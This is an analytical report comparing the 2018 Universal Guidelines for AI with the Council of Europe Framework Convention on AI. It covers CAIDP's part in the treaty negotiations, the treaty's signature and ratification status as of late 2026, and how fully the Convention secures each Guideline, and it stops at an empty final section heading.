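# The Universal Guidelines for AI and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

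## What are the Universal Guidelines for AI and the Framework Convention, and is either binding?

The Universal Guidelines for AI (the Guidelines) are twelve principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, published them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024.

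As of December 2026, neither text is legally binding. The Guidelines are a civil society statement with no legal force of their own. The Convention will bind those that ratify it once enough have done so, but so far only the European Union has.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit based in Washington, DC, promotes the Guidelines and also took part in the treaty work as an observer, meaning it could attend and speak in the committee but not vote. Its involvement in both raises the question of whether the Guidelines influenced the Convention. Influence is hard to show, even though both texts deal with transparency, discrimination and accountability.

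### The twelve Guidelines

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) fits on a single page and contains twelve principles. Two give rights to individuals, seven place obligations on institutions, two are prohibitions, and the last is a duty to shut a system down.

| Kind | Guideline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Transparency | People may know the basis of an AI decision about them, including its factors and logic |
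| Right | Human determination | People may have a person make the final decision |
| Obligation | Identification | The public must be able to learn which institution is responsible for a system |
| Obligation | Fairness | Systems must not reflect unfair bias or discriminate impermissibly |
| Obligation | Assessment and accountability | Institutions must evaluate a system before deploying it, and answer for its decisions |
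| Obligation | Accuracy, reliability and validity | Institutions must ensure that decisions have all three qualities |
| Obligation | Data quality | Institutions must establish where data came from and assure its quality and relevance |
| Obligation | Public safety | Institutions must assess and control the risks of systems that direct physical devices |
| Obligation | Cybersecurity | Institutions must secure their systems against attack |
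| Prohibition | Secret profiling | No institution may set up or keep a secret profiling system |
| Prohibition | Unitary scoring | No national government may give its citizens or residents a general-purpose score |
| Duty to terminate | Termination | An institution must end a system that humans can no longer control |

The Public Voice explained these terms in a memorandum from the same month. "Institutions" are the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI. The Public Voice preferred the word to "organization" because it suggested permanence, with duties that continue for as long as the system does. It left "artificial intelligence" undefined, assuming only that AI involves some automated decision-making, and limited its concern to systems that affect people's rights.

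The ban on unitary scoring, which means assigning people a single all-purpose score, is the only principle addressed to national governments alone. The drafters accepted that companies might also come to score people this way, but thought that competition and regulation could conceivably restrain them. They saw no such restraint on governments.

The memorandum softens some of the Guidelines and makes the assessment obligation stricter. Read literally, the right to human determination would put a person behind every automated decision. The memorandum acknowledges that this is impractical for something like a self-driving vehicle, and instead calls for a human to assess the outcome when an automated system fails. On transparency, the drafters accepted that an individual may be unable to interpret a particular decision, but they still wanted an explanation to be possible. The one-page text calls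 for an "adequate evaluation" before deployment. The memorandum adds that assessment should continue during deployment and that a project should not go ahead if the assessment reveals substantial risks. A comparison with the Convention can therefore depend on whether one reads the short text or the memorandum.

The Public Voice's memorandum describes the Guidelines as a mixture of established principles, drawn from human rights doctrine, data protection law and ethical guidelines, and principles that had not appeared in similar frameworks before. It traces elements of the transparency right to several privacy laws, including Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. The reference list also includes the Council of Europe's work on AI up to 2018. The Council of Europe was therefore a source for the Guidelines, and similarities between the Guidelines and the Framework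 Convention may come from shared sources rather than from the Guidelines' influence.

The Guidelines are worded like a statute ("must", "no institution shall"), but they are not legally binding, and no court or regulator enforces them. A company that ignores them breaks no law unless another rule requires the same thing. The Public Voice knew this and wanted the principles adopted in ethical standards, national law, international agreements and the design of systems. A treaty on AI is the kind of international agreement it had in mind.

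### The Public Voice, EPIC and CAIDP

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group founded in 1994, set up the Public Voice coalition in 1996 to give civil society groups a say in decisions about the future of the internet. The coalition announced the Guidelines in October 2018 at an international conference of data protection and privacy commissioners. EPIC's president at the time was Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who had helped found EPIC. He left in 2020 and founded CAIDP, which made the Guidelines part of its own programme.

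CAIDP (2025) has since written, in a submission on online violence against women and girls to an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council, that the Guidelines were "launched in 2018 by CAIDP". That cannot literally be true, because CAIDP did not yet exist. The original page appeared on The Public Voice's website and does not mention CAIDP. The menu of CAIDP's own website also suggests a later start, since the earliest annual report listed there is for 2020 and the earliest research group is from 2021. The submission's footnote also dates the Guidelines to 18 October 2018, five days before the date on the original.

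The most likely explanation is that CAIDP was claiming its founder's earlier work as its own. This is understandable, but the distinction matters for tracing influence. The Public Voice and EPIC, which ran it, deserve the credit for writing and launching the Guidelines. CAIDP could not have played a part before 2020, when the Council of Europe had already started looking into a treaty.

### The Council of Europe and its treaty

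The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and is based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it, and from the European Council, the EU's summit of national leaders. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, each of which binds only those that choose to join. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws for its members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. Many of its treaties, including Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, are open to countries outside Europe.

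Two expert committees prepared the AI treaty. The Ad hoc Committee on AI (CAHAI) studied its feasibility from 2019 to 2021, and the Committee on AI (CAI) negotiated it from 2022. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the negotiators came from the 46 member states, the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. On 20 March 2024 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, asked the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, for an opinion on the draft. The foreign ministers then adopted the treaty at their annual meeting in Strasbourg on 17 May.

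Adoption only settled the treaty's wording. The Council of Europe opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Some accounts conflate the adoption and signature dates, which is one reason the treaty's age and status can be confusing.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves much of the detail to national law or later agreements. For example, states agreed on general aims in the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, then negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under it. The preamble to the AI treaty also allows for further instruments on specific issues.

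Many of the Convention's articles require a Party (a state or the EU, once it has ratified) to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some result, so a Party whose existing law already achieves the result may not need to pass anything new. Two Parties could also comply with quite different laws, because Article 1 lets them grade their measures by how severe and how probable the harm is, and Article 6 has them apply the principles in ways that suit their own legal systems.

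The Convention also applies to AI developers only indirectly. It places obligations on governments, which must ensure that public bodies and, in one way or another, companies act accordingly, whereas the Guidelines are addressed directly to the institutions that develop and deploy AI systems. Even in force, the Convention would not give a software firm a set of rules it could follow directly.

### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

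A government that signs a treaty endorses the text and signals that it intends to join. Ratification is a separate step in which the state formally consents to be bound, usually after a domestic procedure such as a vote in parliament. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed and still intends to ratify should not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but its signature alone does not oblige it to carry out the treaty's provisions.

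The EU ratified the Framework Convention some twenty months after signing it. It signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the European Parliament later gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. Despite that headline, the EU had already signed, and the vote cleared the way for ratification. This came on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe (2026) marked it at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova.

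Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the Convention before it can take effect. According to the Council of Europe's announcement of the opening for signature, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the last required ratification came on 10 January, for example, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

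Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's public register, gave the following position in late October 2026.

| Group | Signed on 5 September 2024 | Signed later | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states (15) | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | Montenegro (2024); Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina (2025); Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania (2026) | None |
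| Other states (5) | Israel, United States | Canada, Japan, Uruguay (2025) | None |
| European Union | European Union | | 15 May 2026 |

Albania signed the Framework Convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the total to 21 signatures. The Council of Europe gives the same figure. The change log at Overheid.nl had no entry after Albania's, and no report of a further ratification had appeared by early December 2026.

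The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. The Convention therefore still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. None of the fifteen member states that have signed has ratified yet. Even if four ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

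Several secondary accounts misreport the treaty's ratification status. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, said that the treaty had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. The register shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and it does not list France as a separate signatory. A year after the treaty opened for signature, eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* counted signatures from 16 countries and the EU, which matches the register's dates, and described the five required ratifications as still to come.

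Ten states and the EU had signed the Framework Convention by January 2025. One count from that month gives 37, which is the total if the EU is replaced by its 27 member states. The same method would give 47 in late 2026, so even this generous count does not support the claim that more than fifty countries have signed.

That way of counting has a reasonable basis, since under the EU's founding treaties, international agreements the Union concludes also bind its member countries. No EU country has signed the Convention separately. Once the Convention is in force, the Union's ratification would bind all 27 in the areas where the EU has the power to act. Until then, the EU has consented to the Convention but is not bound by it.

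## How did the Guidelines' backers take part in the treaty work, and did they cite the Guidelines?

The Guidelines' backers took part in the treaty work mainly through CAIDP, which answered a consultation, commented on a draft and signed joint statements with other civil society groups. CAIDP did not name the Guidelines in its 2021 consultation reply or in three of the joint statements it signed during the negotiations. Many of its requests resemble the Guidelines, but groups with no known link to them made the same requests. CAIDP and its founder claimed wide influence for the Guidelines elsewhere, in 2023 and 2025.

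### CAHAI and the people around it

The Committee of Ministers gave CAHAI its mandate on 11 September 2019. According to the Council of Europe, CAHAI had to base its feasibility work on broad consultation.

CAIDP was an observer during CAHAI's 2020–2021 term. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists it as part of the Michael Dukakis Institute, a US think tank. The institute already supported the Guidelines, having promoted them on its website in October 2018 and invited people to sign before the launch in Brussels. Another observer, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, had endorsed them in 2018.

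Neither The Public Voice nor EPIC is on the list of observers or among the bodies that commented on the draft treaty in 2022. There is no sign that The Public Voice acted in its own name at any stage.

Peggy Valcke, a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium who endorsed the Guidelines in 2018, had a more central role. CAIDP's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) lists her among hundreds of individual signatories. By 2021 she co-chaired CAHAI's Legal Frameworks Group with Riccardo Villa of Italy. CAHAI had set up this group to prepare elements for a possible binding treaty (Valcke and Villa, 2021, *Progress Report*). The Guidelines could plausibly have influenced the group's work through her without being cited, but her 2018 signature is weak evidence of which texts she relied on three years later.

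### CAIDP's consultation reply of May 2021

CAHAI opened a public consultation on 30 March 2021, according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*. The questionnaire had about fifty questions, most of them multiple choice. CAIDP replied on 7 May, and its answers fill eight pages of the Council of Europe's compilation.

CAIDP wanted a ban on systems proven to violate human rights or undermine democracy, and on systems that pose high risks with high probability. It also supported a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, and completely disagreed that self-regulation by companies was enough. Answering the final open question, it called for an outright ban on systems that use facial or emotion analysis to judge people, which it compared to physiognomy and "scientific racism".

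Several answers are close to the Guidelines.

| Guideline | Nearest answer in CAIDP's reply |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Rather agreed with a right to a meaningful explanation |
| Human determination | Fully agreed that people should be able to demand human review of an algorithmic decision |
| Fairness | Chose non-discrimination as one of the most important principles |
| Assessment and accountability | Wanted human rights impact assessments in a binding instrument |
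| Unitary scoring | Fully agreed that public institutions should not use AI for "social scoring" |
| Termination | No equivalent, although CAIDP wanted bans on harmful systems |

These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because CAHAI wrote the statements and respondents only said how far they agreed. The proposal to bar public institutions from social scoring was already in the questionnaire when CAIDP answered it. It also concerned using AI to promote or discredit a way of life or opinion, whereas the Guidelines forbid a national government to give people a general-purpose score for any reason.

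CAIDP was also less firm on transparency than one might expect, given that it promoted the Guidelines and they begin with a right to transparency. It only "rather" agreed with the right to an explanation, while another respondent "fully" agreed. When CAHAI asked for the most important legal principles, CAIDP chose human dignity, freedom of expression and assembly, non-discrimination, personal integrity and the possibility of challenging a decision. It left out transparency and explainability, which were also options. The wording of the explanation question may be part of the reason. The question was about showing how an algorithm reached its output, and The Public Voice had accepted in 2018 that an individual might not be able to interpret a particular decision.

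CAIDP had at least two good opportunities to mention the Guidelines in its answers to the questionnaire. CAHAI first asked what definition of AI it should use. CAIDP recommended using none, which was also The Public Voice's approach in 2018. But for guidance on assessing AI systems, CAIDP pointed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights rather than the Guidelines.

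Later, CAHAI asked for examples of effective instruments, binding or non-binding. CAIDP answered that there were "no existing instruments that effectively regulate" the design, development or use of AI. It then ticked a box saying that existing legal instruments lacked specific principles for AI, although the Guidelines are a set of such principles. CAIDP may have answered this way because it was arguing for a binding treaty, and its case was stronger if nothing already in place worked.

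One phrase in the reply could be mistaken for a reference to the Guidelines. Under "other mechanisms", CAIDP proposed that countries "commit to these principles" when they develop or buy AI for public services, but it did not say which principles it meant.

### CAHAI's recommendations and the first draft of the treaty

CAIDP sent CAHAI a further statement on 23 November 2021, a week before the committee's final meeting. In an undated passage on its treaty page, probably from this statement, CAIDP supported the CAHAI draft's "strong emphasis on transparency, accountability, fairness, and redress" and asked for a legally binding instrument covering all sectors. Transparency, accountability and fairness are also in the Guidelines, but CAIDP was praising a draft that already contained them.

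CAHAI adopted its paper on the possible elements of a legal framework at its meeting of 30 November to 2 December 2021. Two working groups, including the one Valcke co-chaired, had drafted it, and the Council of Europe (2021) noted that they took the consultation results into account. The paper supported a binding treaty, which was CAIDP's main request. The Council of Europe's explanatory report presents it as part of the Convention's origins, so if CAIDP's 2021 submissions affected the treaty, they probably did so through this paper.

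In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, four other observer organisations regretted that many governments wanted to narrow the future treaty and weaken its safeguards. Homo Digitalis signed the statement, but CAIDP did not.

CAI took over from CAHAI and held its first meeting in Rome on 4–6 April 2022. As negotiations opened, CAIDP supported AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement ahead of negotiations on legal framework on AI*, which warned that CAHAI's recommendations fell short. The groups wanted the treaty to reinforce existing human rights law and to cover both national security and civilian uses of technology that also has military uses. They also asked to keep a meaningful role in the process.

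CAI's chair then produced a "zero draft", a first text for discussion. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes nine pages from CAIDP. Comments from other bodies show that the draft contained bans at this point. ALLAI, a civil society group, welcomed three of them:

- emotion recognition and biometric categorisation by public authorities
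- social scoring that determines access to essential services
- public-sector systems that are unnecessary for, or incompatible with, a democratic society.

The ban on social scoring looks like the Guidelines' ban on unitary scoring, but it could have had other sources. CAHAI had already asked about social scoring in 2021. Malta also mentioned that several legislative bodies were proposing AI rules at the time, and objected that the proposals dealt with activities such as social scoring instead of AI itself. Japan thought all three bans were too ambitious, and Sweden asked why the drafters had chosen these particular systems. The final text replaced the bans with a requirement that each Party assess whether a ban is needed.

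The European Union then asked CAI to slow down while the EU settled its own position. It suggested working on less consequential parts, such as the preamble, and aligning the treaty with its AI Act. CAIDP and seven other endorsers objected in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. The groups replied that the AI Act mainly regulated a market, while the treaty was meant to protect fundamental rights. To show that international bodies could move quickly, they cited the AI work of the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO. They did not mention the Guidelines, but a civil society text would not have helped them show how fast governments can agree.

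### Exclusion from the drafting group

At CAI's third meeting, in Strasbourg on 11–13 January 2023, the negotiating states decided to keep civil society observers out of the drafting group. On 17 January CAIDP protested in a statement with AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials. CAIDP pointed out that it had contributed to the Council of Europe's AI work for more than two years. Civil society organisations also wrote to CAI's secretariat asking to observe the drafting sessions.

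The protest failed. In *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), published on 4 July, eleven organisations including CAIDP complained that states were still excluding them from formal and informal drafting meetings. They argued that this broke CAI's own terms of reference, which included strengthening civil society's participation.

Observers could still comment from outside, because CAI published drafts in February, July and December 2023, but they could not propose wording in the room or see which arguments persuaded the negotiators. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) describes Rotenberg, CAIDP's founder, as having taken part in the "development and drafting" of the treaty as a member of CAHAI and CAI. According to Digital Watch, however, CAI's members were representatives of member states, and CAIDP was only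 an observer.

### The joint statements of 2023 and 2024

On 28 January, CAIDP and six other organisations asked in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) for CAHAI's recommendations to be the baseline for the treaty, even though several of the organisations had called those recommendations inadequate the year before. They also asked for coverage of the private sector and national security, bans on systems with unacceptable risks, mandatory public impact assessments, effective redress and independent oversight.

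This statement is the strongest evidence that CAIDP did not use the negotiations to promote the Guidelines. The signatories listed the earlier norms on which the Convention should build: the OECD AI Principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, statements by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the Council of Europe's own work on AI. They also noted that 28 January was the anniversary of Convention 108 and hoped that CAI would continue in its spirit. They left out the Guidelines, although CAIDP promoted them and two other signatories, Homo Digitalis and the European consumer organisation BEUC, had endorsed them, possibly because they thought governments would give more weight to texts from international bodies.

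The July statement was more detailed, with eight requests. The organisations wanted a broad definition of AI, covering every algorithmic system used to make or support decisions about people. Two years earlier, CAIDP had asked for no definition. The organisations also wanted a public register of AI systems used by public authorities. They objected to recasting established human rights as "principles", because states could then treat them as guidelines to interpret under national law. They cited the European Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter, a UN human rights treaty and the UN's principles on business in support of the right to a remedy. Again, they did not name the Guidelines.

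Some of these requests succeeded. The Convention requires Parties to provide remedies and set up independent oversight. The objection about principles failed, because Article 6 still lets each Party apply them in ways that suit its own legal system.

The last months of negotiation centred on who the treaty would cover. In January 2024 CAIDP sought signatures for a citizens' declaration on the talks. It then joined the campaign behind the *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024) of 5 March, which demanded that the treaty cover the public and private sectors equally and give no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. More than 90 other organisations and prominent academics were involved, according to CAIDP's *EU Implements AI Regulations and Data Protection Measures Ahead of 2024 Elections*.

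Governments did not meet either demand in full. When CAI finished the text that month, CAIDP was "disappointed" that the treaty did not fully cover private-sector systems, which CAIDP thought had the greatest impact. It was also concerned about the security and defence exemptions, but recognised that the outcome was significant. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Parliamentary Assembly also regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally.

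Despite these reservations, CAIDP went on to campaign for governments to sign and ratify the treaty. It reports that it has sent public statements as part of this campaign, with support from dozens of affiliated AI experts. So far only the EU has ratified, and there is no evidence that the campaign affected its decision.

### Did CAIDP cite the Guidelines at all?

CAIDP did not name the Guidelines in its consultation reply, its response to the EU's request for delay, or the joint statements of January and July 2023. A citation is more likely in its own November 2021 statement or its comments on the zero draft, because CAIDP did not have to agree on the wording with partners. A citation in either would show that CAIDP had presented the Guidelines to the negotiators, but not that the negotiators used them.

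CAIDP has credited the Guidelines much more readily outside the negotiations. It held a conference for their fifth anniversary on 5 October 2023, while CAI was still working on the treaty. In its announcement, CAIDP wrote that many of the principles "have been adopted in national law and international AI policy frameworks". It mentioned the EU's AI Act and planned US legislation, but not the Council of Europe treaty.

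Rotenberg made a bolder claim in May 2025, in his introductory note to the Convention in *International Legal Materials*, a journal that reprints treaties and other legal documents. He wrote that the legal frameworks for AI developed by international organisations "began with" the Guidelines. This is hard to accept as written, because the Guidelines have no legal force and a civil society coalition published them. They were not the first AI principles either, since The Public Voice's references include the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and Japanese guidelines for AI research from 2016.

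Rotenberg led EPIC when the Guidelines appeared, so he also had an interest in their reputation, but he did not claim that the Convention came from them. He placed it "alongside" the other frameworks, traced it to a 2019 call by the Parliamentary Assembly, and wrote that it built on the Council of Europe's work on cybercrime and data protection.

### Common sources

That history supports the other explanation for similarities between the two texts, which is that both drew on older Council of Europe law. The Public Voice had traced ideas in the Guidelines to Convention 108, and the treaty's negotiators were working for the organisation that produced that convention, so they could have found those ideas without the Guidelines.

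The Parliamentary Assembly had its own list of AI principles, which CAIDP reproduces on its treaty page. The list covers transparency, fairness and justice, human responsibility for decisions, safety and security, and privacy and data protection. The first four overlap with the Guidelines. The Convention has a general principle on privacy, but the Guidelines' twelve principles do not include one.

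In June 2020, CAHAI also received *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a survey of AI ethics documents from companies, research institutions and public bodies. The committee therefore had many sets of principles to choose from before CAIDP answered its questionnaire.

None of this rules out influence by the Guidelines. The Assembly's list dates from 2020, two years after the Guidelines, and the people who drafted it may have known them. A shared commitment to transparency or fairness is weak evidence of influence, because those ideas were widely available. The Guidelines' duty to terminate an uncontrollable system and their ban on unitary scoring would be better evidence if they appeared in the Convention, since neither is on the Assembly's list.

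## Does the Convention secure the rights and duties in the Guidelines?

The Convention secures the first nine Guidelines only in part. It matches one, goes further than another and covers six in weaker terms. It has no equivalent to the duty to tell the public which institution is responsible for an AI system. It adds protections that the Guidelines lack, including remedies and a way to complain.

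In this table, "weaker" means that the Convention covers the same matter but requires less, and "absent" means that its closest article covers something else.

| Guideline | Nearest articles | Verdict | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8, 14 | Weaker | Affected people receive information "where appropriate and applicable" |
| Human determination | 8, 15 | Weaker | "Effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights", with no mention of a human decision |
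| Identification | 8, 15(2) | Absent | People learn that they face an AI system "rather than with a human", not who is responsible for it |
| Fairness | 10 | Matched | Respect for "the prohibition of discrimination" and measures towards "fair, just and equitable outcomes" |
| Assessment and accountability | 9, 16 | Stronger | Risk measures must "apply iteratively" and include monitoring and documentation |
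| Accuracy, reliability and validity | 12 | Weaker | Measures "to promote the reliability" of systems, "as appropriate" |
| Data quality | 12 | Weaker | Measures "could include" requirements on "adequate quality" |
| Public safety | 12, 16 | Weaker | Risks "to human rights, democracy, and the rule of law", with no specific duty for physical devices |
| Cybersecurity | 12, 16 | Weaker | Measures "could include" requirements on "security" |

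### Duties on states instead of rights for individuals

The Guidelines give rights directly to "all individuals". The Convention places its obligations on states, so people benefit from most of its articles only through what their state does. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official but non-binding commentary on the Convention, the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights.

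The measures that a Party must "adopt or maintain" need not be laws. Administrative guidance, internal procedures, court decisions and even non-binding measures may also count. But the Council of Europe expects each Party to first assess the risks in a given context and then decide whether its existing measures deal with them. On this reading, a government that had never examined how its agencies use AI could not comply merely by citing an old discrimination law.

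Other phrases weaken the Convention's duties further. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, noted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) that a duty to "seek to ensure" something is weaker than a duty to "ensure" it. She also noted that "as appropriate for the context" lets a Party argue that a safeguard is inappropriate in some contexts.

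In its December 2021 paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), CAHAI leaned towards a treaty that combined some direct rights with obligations on states, so that Parties would apply it more uniformly. Early drafts contained rights for "AI subjects", the people whom a system affects, but Stoyanova found that the negotiators had removed them by July 2023.

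She argues that abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the Convention's obligations, and that its principles can help courts interpret existing human rights. That may happen, but people would then have to wait for courts to work out what the principles mean for them.

### How much must people be told about a decision?

The transparency Guideline gives people the right to know the factors, logic and techniques behind an AI decision about them. Article 8 of the Convention is more general and requires "adequate" transparency, adjusted to the context and the risks.

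Article 14 is more specific. It requires states to ensure that relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies. Affected people must also receive it, but only where this is appropriate and applicable. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed".

According to the explanatory report, each Party may judge for itself, consistently with human rights law, whether an effect is significant and whether a system substantially informed a decision. Stoyanova objects that human rights law normally requires a remedy for minor interferences as well as serious ones. These thresholds should do limited damage in practice, because Article 21 prevents the Convention from reducing rights people already have. A Party could use the thresholds to narrow the Convention's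 new duties, but not to take away an existing right of appeal.

The explanatory report comes closer to the transparency Guideline than the Convention's articles do. It describes transparency as including understandable explanations of why a system produced a result, as far as technically feasible, and suggests that a list of the factors involved could be enough. But it also tells Parties to balance disclosure against trade secrets, privacy, national security and other interests. The Guideline has no such exceptions.

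### Is there a right to a human decision?

The Guidelines give everyone the right to "a final determination made by a person". No article of the Convention mentions a human decision or human review. Article 8 requires oversight, but audits, certification or a supervisory authority could provide it. The case that the Convention secures this right therefore depends mainly on Article 15(1), which requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" when a system significantly affects people's human rights.

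The explanatory report provides the best argument for reading human review into this article. It says the guarantees should "for instance" include human oversight, in which people with the necessary competence, training and authority review a decision before or after it is made.

However, this is only an example in a non-binding commentary. Article 15(1) also ties the guarantees to "applicable international and domestic law", and the explanatory report describes the article's purpose as keeping existing guarantees available and effective when AI is involved. A country that already lets people appeal to an official must make sure that the appeal still works for AI decisions, but a country without such an appeal could reasonably argue that Article 15 does not require it to create one.

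CAHAI's proposal was much clearer. For the public sector, it called for a "mandatory right to human review" of decisions that an AI system takes or informs, unless legitimate overriding grounds exclude it. Public authorities would also have had to set up adequate human review and explain what role AI played in decisions about people. In the public and private sectors, people would have had a right to deal with a human in addition to or instead of an AI system when their legal rights or other significant interests were at stake, subject to exceptions in law.

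Under CAHAI's proposal, a machine could decide first and a person could review the decision later, whereas the right in the Guidelines, read literally, requires a person to make the final decision. The difference mostly disappears if one follows The Public Voice's memorandum, which calls for human assessment when a system fails. On that reading, CAHAI's proposal was broader, because it did not make review depend on a failure.

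The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still included a right to human review. It applied where an AI system made or substantially informed a decision affecting human rights, and states could restrict it only by law, where necessary and proportionate. The July 2023 draft omitted this right, along with others. Since the negotiators removed the right, it is hard to argue that Article 15 still grants it.

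Stoyanova thinks Article 7, which requires respect for human dignity and individual autonomy, could in some contexts also support a right not to be subject to AI decisions. That is possible, but a court would have to accept the argument.

People may have a stronger claim under data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The World’s First Binding Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points to the modernised Convention 108, another Council of Europe treaty, which gives individuals a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. This right is narrower than the one CAHAI proposed, which also covered decisions that AI merely informed.

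### Knowing that it is a machine, and knowing who is responsible

Under Article 15(2), states must seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. The explanatory report gives the example of a chatbot on a government website. No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious, or if a notice would defeat the system's purpose, as in some law enforcement work.

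A user could read such a notice and still not know which company developed the chatbot or which agency is responsible for its answers. The Guidelines' identification obligation covers this information. It also applies even when no one interacts with the system, so a journalist could use it to find out who is behind a system that works in the background.

The memorandum to the Guidelines brings the two texts somewhat closer. The Public Voice wanted people to know the identity of both the AI system and the institution responsible for it, because a system may hold a great deal of information about someone who does not know who operates it. Article 15(2) of the Convention partly meets the aim of identifying the system. But the one-page Guidelines mention only the institution, and no article of the Convention requires anyone to name it publicly.

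Article 9, on accountability, does not fill the gap. The explanatory report calls for clear lines of responsibility that make it possible to trace a decision to particular people or organisations. A regulator or court could trace a decision this way without the public learning who was responsible.

In the Council of Europe paper, CAHAI had come closer to the Guideline by proposing public registers of AI systems in the public sector, listing each system's purpose and those involved in developing and deploying it. It proposed them for a separate instrument on the public sector, which might or might not be binding. CAIDP and ten other organisations also asked for a public register in July 2023, but the Convention does not require one.

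### Fairness, assessment and accountability

The two texts match most closely on fairness. The Guidelines prohibit "unfair bias" and impermissible discrimination. Article 10(1) of the Convention requires measures "with a view to ensuring" respect for equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing law defines them. This is narrower than the Guidelines, since a system can be unfair without being unlawful. Article 10(2) compensates by requiring measures to overcome inequalities and achieve fair outcomes, in line with each Party's human rights obligations.

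The explanatory report also lists several ways in which bias can enter a system:

- the developers' own stereotypes
- training data that does not represent the population
- use in a setting that is already biased
- people trusting a system's output without questioning it.

The Public Voice had a similar concern in 2018. In its memorandum, it asked for an assessment of unfair effects that existed before an AI system or that the system might amplify.

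The Convention goes further than the Guidelines on assessment. The Guidelines require an adequate evaluation before deployment. Article 16 of the Convention requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's lifecycle. These must include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. States must also consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights a system may affect.

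The Guidelines are still stricter on one point. They allow institutions to deploy a system "only after" evaluating it, and the memorandum adds that a project with substantial risks should not go ahead. Article 16 of the Convention only requires states to have measures that "seek to ensure" an adequate response to harmful effects, and does not make a satisfactory assessment a condition of deployment.

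The Convention comes closer to matching the Guidelines on accountability. The Guidelines make institutions responsible for the decisions of their AI systems, while Article 9 requires states to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States can do this through civil liability, criminal law or administrative procedures.

The Council of Europe has also published HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI's policy group commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), the method has four parts:

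1. an analysis of the system's context and risk factors
2. engagement with people it may affect
3. an assessment of the risks and impacts
4. a plan to reduce harm and provide remedies.

For a system that decides benefit claims, the assessors would consider how serious and how likely wrong refusals are, how many people they could affect, and whether later payments could undo the harm. They would also ask at the start whether AI is a suitable solution. In The Public Voice's memorandum, assessment similarly serves to decide whether a system should exist.

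The Committee of Ministers approved the HUDERIA methodology in February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later. HUDERIA is voluntary, and the Council of Europe states that it is not an aid to interpreting the Convention. A Party can use another method, or only parts of HUDERIA, as long as it meets the requirements of Article 16.

### Accuracy, data quality, safety and security

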